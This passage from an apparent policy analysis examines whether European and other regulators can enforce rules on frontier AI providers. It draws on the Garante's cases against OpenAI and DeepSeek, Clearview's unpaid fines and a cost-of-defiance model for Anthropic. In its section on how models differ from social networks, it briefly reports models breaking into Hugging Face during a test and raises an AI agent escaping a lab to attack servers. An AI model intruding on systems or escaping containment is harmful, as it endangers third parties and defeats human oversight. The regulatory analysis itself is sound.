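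In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the original breaches. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A Rome court annulled it in March 2026. OpenAI had changed the product within four weeks of the order, but the fine has so far achieved nothing.

#### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025 a chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became popular worldwide. On 28 January the Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and whether it stored the data in China. The two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

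DeepSeek's legal position was weak because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians had been downloading the app. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, but many people in Italy could still use the website. DeepSeek had also published its models with open weights, so anyone could download and run them without using its service.

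DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, and downloads resumed in April after it revised its privacy policy.

DeepSeek later cooperated with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 over the company's failure to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek offered better warnings, and around the turn of the year the authority made the offer binding and closed the case. Within a year of denying that it was subject to Italian law, DeepSeek was negotiating with an Italian authority. But the competition authority was asking for much less than the privacy regulator, which had objected to what data DeepSeek collected and where it kept the data. DeepSeek could add a warning without changing how it handled data.

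#### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet so that customers, mainly police forces, can identify people from a picture. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed an order to stop collecting French residents' data and delete what it already had. The Dutch regulator fined it a further €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the EU total to €95.7 million.

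No EU regulator has reported receiving any of this money. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch regulator responded by investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which could lead to the managers' arrest if they travelled to Europe. Neither effort is known to have led to a penalty.

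Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because the company served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that British data protection law did apply to Clearview, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined one of Clearview's customers, rather than Clearview itself. The Swedish police had to pay 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used the service unlawfully. The fine could not make Clearview delete anyone's photograph, but it could discourage other Swedish authorities from using the service.

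Clearview has made its largest known concessions in the United States. In 2022 it settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop giving most private companies in the country access to its database. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the settlement gave people whose faces the company had collected a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million.

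## Which of these tools would work on a frontier AI provider

Clearview AI is not known to have paid any of its EU fines, but it settled cases in the United States, where it is based. OpenAI and Anthropic have much more to lose in Europe than Clearview did, so European regulators can probably obtain documents from them, have outsiders test their models and get them to change what they sell in Europe. Regulators are much less likely to make either company slow down its work on new models in California. These are inferences from the platform disputes and the companies' finances, because no frontier AI provider has yet openly defied a regulator under a law written for such models.

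### What a fine would cost Anthropic

Anthropic is a good test case because it has published its accounts to sell shares. The AI Act limits a fine to 3% of a large provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 is about $138 million.

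That limit is about to rise steeply. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine from January 2027 will be about $1.5 billion, eleven times the current limit.

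Accounting also affects the limit. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that the two companies count some sales through cloud partners differently, so 3% of turnover may burden one more than the other.

Under the decision rule set out earlier, a company gains by defying a regulator when

C > (p × F) + (q × V)

The fine, F, is at most $1.5 billion for a decision in 2027. The chance of collecting it, p, should be high, because Anthropic provides Claude.ai in the EU through an Irish subsidiary and European customers owe it money. Suppose p is 90%.

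Estimating V, the value of the European market, requires a bigger assumption. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. If the EU accounts for a little under half of that, its share of total revenue is 15%. If sales stay at $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, the European market is worth $10.2 billion a year. If q, the chance of losing that market for a year, is 5%, the expected cost of defiance is about $1.9 billion.

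Whether that is enough depends on what the regulator wants. The table also assumes that Anthropic's newest model brings in 30% of the company's revenue, both in Europe and elsewhere.

| Demand | Assumed cost of complying | Cheaper choice for the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply documents and pay for outside tests | $0.1 billion | Comply |
| Withdraw the newest model from the EU for six months | $1.5 billion | Comply, narrowly |
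| Hold back the newest model everywhere for six months | $10.2 billion | Defy |

The Commission cannot directly order a worldwide delay, but a demand to stop training or redo safety work could have that effect. The delay would cost the company $10.2 billion, which happens to equal a year of its European sales. Allowing for the fine, the company would do better to defy the Commission unless it thought the chance of losing European sales for a year was at least about 87%.

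These rough sums overstate the cost of a delay, because they count lost revenue rather than lost profit and ignore that some customers denied the newest model would buy an older one. But the comparison between the second and third rows should still hold with better numbers, since it depends mainly on Europe being a small part of the company's sales.

Anthropic could also afford the fine. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion, nearly a hundred times the maximum. A fine might hurt Anthropic more by lowering its share price, because a company selling shares has to tell investors about investigations.

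### Who a block would hurt

The best evidence of what happens when people lose access to a leading model comes from the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it obtained an export licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees and arrived at 5:21 pm. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the models were offline by 10:29 pm.

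Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, Americans included. It said this was the only way to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not tell which customers were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, now advises AI developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

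The models came back about three weeks later. Anthropic's older models had stayed available throughout, so most customers had something to fall back on. At least one customer, Legion, filed a federal complaint describing the harm to its business as immediate, irreparable and existential, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Plaintiffs have good reason to describe harm in strong terms, and an investor newsletter is not the best source, but losing access to a model is plainly a problem for a business built on it.

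A European block on a frontier AI provider would also disrupt the European companies and public bodies that rely on its models. When Brazil blocked X, users could post elsewhere or wait, but a hospital that has built a model into its records system would have to replace part of that system, and it would complain to the government that ordered the block. Providers know that this makes a regulator less likely to order one.

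How much a block would hurt users also depends on how many providers it covers. If one company defied the Commission while its rivals complied, customers could move to the rivals. Competition appears to be strong, since Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Customers who had taken the trouble to switch might not return, whereas X got most of its Brazilian audience back. A block on a single provider is therefore a more credible threat than it first appears, and would cost the company more.

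If every American provider rejected the same European rule, the Commission would be in a much weaker position. Fortune (2026) writes that foreign customers might turn to homegrown models, but that China has its own while "Europe has no real answer". That slightly undersells the French developer Mistral AI, and European companies could also run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. But anyone who needs the most capable models would be worse off.

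The block itself would be awkward to carry out. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through distributors such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney. Network operators could block Anthropic's own website, but they could not block Amazon's cloud without cutting off the many other businesses it hosts. Brazil had this difficulty when X moved behind Cloudflare. The Commission would need Amazon and Google to stop reselling the model in Europe. Both would probably obey a lawful order, because they have large European businesses, but an order under the AI Act binds only the model's provider.

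Providers have sometimes chosen to keep products out of Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. OpenAI released Sora, its video generator, in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU the following February. Meta refused companies based in the EU a licence for the versions of its Llama models that can interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

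Two of these three cases were delays of two or three months, which suggests that the European market was worth some extra legal work. Withholding a product also resembles geoblocking more than defiance, and it may be all the regulator needs if its concern is the product's effect on Europeans.

### Where a model differs from a social network

X harms Brazilians through posts they can see, so a block in Brazil removes most of the harm there. Frontier models may pose their most serious risks before anyone outside the company uses them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a European block on ChatGPT would not have prevented it. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a server in Frankfurt whether or not Germans can buy the model. Losing European sales would leave the developer with less money for training, but on the assumption used above it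 would keep 85% of its revenue.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the Commission can order a recall, but the developer cannot retrieve the copies. Hosting sites could delete the files, though this would deter casual users more than determined ones. Copies of the Wakeley video also survived, but a video does most of its damage when a large platform spreads it, while an attacker may need only one private copy of a model. Open weights do help regulators in one way, because outside experts can examine them without the developer's cooperation.

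Delay also matters more with a frontier AI provider. Daily penalties, action plans and second chances are useful only if late compliance still helps. X relabelled its checkmarks years late, but the change could still help people who used X afterwards. If someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, better safeguards six months later won't help the victims.

The two industries overlap here, since the deaths linked to the suicide forum were irreversible and much of the harm from AI recurs. Even late action can reduce recurring harm. X's late restrictions on Grok, for example, presumably spared some people from having their photographs altered. Penalties after the event therefore suit recurring harms, but not rare and catastrophic ones, which have already happened by the time the regulator has a breach to punish.

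Regulators also have more trouble inspecting AI models than public posts. Anyone can read a public post or test a released model, but only the developer can test a model it keeps for its own staff. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to such a model, but the maximum fine for refusing is no higher than the maximum for breaking the main rules. A company that expected evaluators to find a serious breach might therefore prefer to keep them out, unless the Commission could prove both the refusal and the breach and fine it for each.

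### Cloud, chips and other points of control

Britain's disruption orders work through payment firms, search engines and internet providers. Frontier AI providers also depend on other companies, in some ways more heavily.

| Point of control | Who holds it | Use so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud hosting | Mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are American companies | Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in 2021 by its own choice; no known use by a regulator against a frontier AI provider |
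| Chips | Nvidia (design), TSMC in Taiwan (manufacture), ASML in the Netherlands (machines), and the governments that license their exports | The United States has restricted exports to China since 2022 |
| App stores | Apple and Google | DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian stores in 2025 |
| Payment | Card networks and banks | No known use against a frontier AI provider |
| Government purchasing | Each government | The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 |
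| Conditions before release | Whoever controls access to a market | The United States has a voluntary scheme; the EU requires no prior approval |

Cloud companies could cut a customer off, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that they could also help enforce AI rules by securing models against theft, keeping records and verifying what customers use their computers for. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed bank-style identity checks on customers who buy more than a set amount of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such checks on foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without finalising them.

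Anthropic and OpenAI clearly depend on cloud providers. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to Rijo. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter based on leaked accounts, reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft. If these suppliers withdrew, either company would have to stop most of its work.

A European regulator would find it hard to use that dependence as leverage. It could order Amazon to stop serving Anthropic from data centres in Europe, but Anthropic could move the work to American ones. The suppliers would also resist. A card company loses almost nothing by dropping 4chan, but Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and earn money from reselling its models. The dependence may not last either, since Anthropic is developing its own dedicated infrastructure. To cover such cases,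 the know-your-customer proposal suggested that large companies might have to keep the same records about computers they use themselves.

Chip controls work slowly because they limit how much computing power a developer can add, but not its use of the chips it already has. DeepSeek trained a strong model on chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within an earlier American limit. Europe does have an unusual form of control, because ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. But ASML sells to chip manufacturers rather than AI companies, so if the Dutch government restricted sales to put pressure on OpenAI, it would hurt every other buyer of advanced chips, including European industry.

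Cutting off access to app stores and card payments looks less useful here than it was against consumer platforms. Subscriptions brought in less than 20% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to Eastmoney, and most of the rest came from businesses that pay by usage. Removing the Claude app from phones would annoy many people but cost the company little. OpenAI has a larger consumer business, so it would probably lose more.

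The one clear attempt to use government purchasing power on a provider aimed to loosen the company's restrictions. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists the dispute among the risks it describes to investors. Anthropic has not given way, so even losing a very large customer does not always change a provider's policy. European governments could use the same power more mildly, and without a new regulator, by buying only from providers that accept outside testing.

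Conditions that a company must meet before release have an advantage over all of these tools, because they shift the harm of delay onto the company. X kept its restrictions on researchers for years while the Commission investigated, and the delay hurt X very little. A company that needs approval before it can sell a model loses sales every week the argument continues. It also has a reason to answer questions fully and quickly, which Twitter never had when eSafety questioned it.

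The United States has only voluntary pre-release review. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a framework for the government to examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, according to ABC News. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". The cloud analyst David Linthicum makes the opposing case in Fortune, warning that sudden intervention has a "chilling effect" on research because a company may hesitate to release its next model. His objection is mainly to unpredictable orders, so it applies less to a fixed test with a deadline, although a slow or badly designed test would still keep useful products from people.

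Conditions of sale can also influence what a company does abroad in a way that a block cannot. American drug regulators inspect factories in other countries and refuse imports from those that fail. The EU could similarly keep a model off the European market until the company provides evidence of how it trained the model and contained it during tests. The company could still refuse and give up the sales, and the condition would not cover a model that it never intended to sell.

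### Do European rules spread abroad?

If companies apply European rules everywhere, the Commission needs less power over their conduct in their home countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) described two ways it can happen. Companies may change their products worldwide because of an EU rule, or other governments may copy the rule into their own law. The paper tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the AI Act, and that large American technology companies were especially likely to change systems the Act calls high-risk.

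Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more sceptical the same year. He expected the Act to have a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect, since companies could confine many of the changes to Europe. Both analyses were based on a draft written before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most here.

The outcome for each rule probably depends on whether a company can cheaply maintain two versions of its product. Platforms usually can. X replaced the word "verified" only in the European Economic Area, and it geoblocks posts one country at a time. An AI provider can do the same with anything it adds after training, such as a warning, an age check or a filter on answers. But training is so expensive that a company would not want to do it twice, so a rule about training data, or about tests during development, could affect the model that everyone uses.

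This gives some reason to expect the AI Act to have wider effects than the DSA. But a company will accept a European rule about training only while the European market is worth the trouble of complying. The rules most likely to spread are therefore those that are easy to follow, such as a requirement to write a risk assessment. A rule that made the model less capable or delayed it by months would give the company a reason to build for the rest of the world and leave Europe with an older version.

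There is little evidence that other governments copy the EU's AI rules. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's code of practice similarly asks them to write one, but American companies already had such documents before the law or the code existed. Both governments may have borrowed the idea from the industry.

### Do AI providers have more to lose than X?

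Frontier AI providers may well comply where X did not. They sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers would object to buying from a company in open conflict with a regulator. Anthropic has opened six offices in Europe (Anthropic) and needs to hire and keep staff there. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the code of practice and answered the Commission's questions.

Ownership may matter as well. Musk could commit X to a fight more or less alone. Under the structure Anthropic has planned for its stock market listing, a company belonging to its seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder votes, but a separate trust will choose a majority of the board (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). No one person at Anthropic could therefore decide to defy a regulator without consulting others. The same is not true of every AI provider, since Musk also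 controls xAI.

There are also reasons to doubt this case. The companies' European business is large, but smaller than their user numbers suggest. In 2025 nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Anthropic, but only about a third of the company's revenue did. The amount they could lose at home has grown even faster. If a company believes that whoever builds the most capable model first will dominate the market, a six-month delay could cost it far more than the $10.2 billion in the example above.

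So far, the Commission has also asked these companies only for easy procedural steps, such as signing a code and answering questions. X eventually took steps like these too. The providers' good record shows that they prefer to avoid a dispute over paperwork, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if the Commission told them to withdraw their best-selling model.

With its small staff, the AI Office could easily fall behind a company that cooperates, and this may be a more likely problem than defiance. Such a company can supply thousands of pages, argue in good faith about what the Act covers, and release two new models before the Commission has finished reviewing the old one.

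### When only the home government can compel a company

Anthropic obeyed the June order within about five hours while saying publicly that it disagreed. In the platform disputes, only India's threat to prosecute X's local employees has made an objecting company comply similarly quickly. Both companies probably complied because they had people the government could prosecute. Anthropic's executives, offices and most valuable property are in the United States, and the Commerce Department had threatened criminal as well as civil penalties. In terms of the decision rule, p was close to one and the whole company was at risk.

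The American government also got promises from Anthropic. Its letter lifting the controls said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on procedures for later models, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The department kept the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke these promises. Indonesia made a similar threat when it let Grok return, but it could only close its own market.

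The episode does not support leaving the matter to the home government. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around one model's safeguards, and that other companies' models could do the same things. Anthropic is not a neutral party, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, confirmed to a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision, and said that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). DW reports that the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 before it lifted the controls altogether. Foreign customers had no say in these decisions. A country that relies on American models is exposed to American decisions to cut off its access or to leave the models unregulated.

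The US government may well be unwilling to help a European regulator slow down an American company, unless American officials have their own concerns about the company's model. It has refused to help French prosecutors, applied to join X's case against the Commission, and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a model.

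California could partly fill the gap, since it can sue both companies at home. But as a second home government, it would have little influence over them without much larger penalties or the power to stop an activity.

Other countries can still set terms for their own markets without help from the developer's home government. They can make companies liable in local courts for the damage their models cause, and protect the hospitals, banks and networks that an escaped or misused model might attack. These measures would reduce the harm from a careless developer abroad, but they would not let a regulator enter a laboratory in San Francisco and stop a training run.

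### Agreements and joint market conditions

States could sign a treaty obliging a developer's home government to inspect it when another member had good evidence of danger, and to enforce other members' fines that met agreed standards. That would remove the obstacle Ofcom faces in collecting its fines from 4chan. The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed in 2024. It sets general duties for governments but gives no regulator the power to inspect a company in another country.

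A treaty like this is easier to imagine for catastrophic risks than for speech. Governments cannot agree on what a platform should remove, because American law protects posts that are illegal in Germany or Brazil, but no government wants strangers to have help making biological weapons. Governments might still disagree about which model was dangerous, and each would worry about revealing its best companies' secrets to a rival's inspectors.

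Countries outside the United States could also set the same conditions for sale without it. In the worked example, the EU alone could make a six-month worldwide delay the cheaper choice for Anthropic only if the company put the chance of losing Europe for a year at about 87% or more. If every country outside the United States joined in threatening to close its market, a third of the company's revenue, or about $23 billion a year, would be at stake, and a chance of about 39% would be enough. The real figures will differ, but a group of countries can plausibly enforce a demand with a much less certain threat than one of them would need alone.

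Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme in 2023. An international body would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that each country's own regulation met a common standard. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The aim is to make the home government willing to regulate, because its whole industry would lose markets if it did not.

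Coalitions like these tend to be fragile. Each member would be tempted to let the banned model in, especially if it had no good substitute and businesses in competing countries were using one. The United States could also offer tariff exemptions to countries that left, and the reported delay to the Commission's decision on X suggests that such offers can work. The Chinese government would also have to take part, or developers there could keep publishing open weights that anyone in a member country could download.

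A modest version seems more achievable. Britain, the EU and a few others could accept the same test results, so that a company had to pass one demanding test instead of several different ones. Providers would have a commercial reason to support this because it would save them time, and a company that refused the test would be shut out of several markets.
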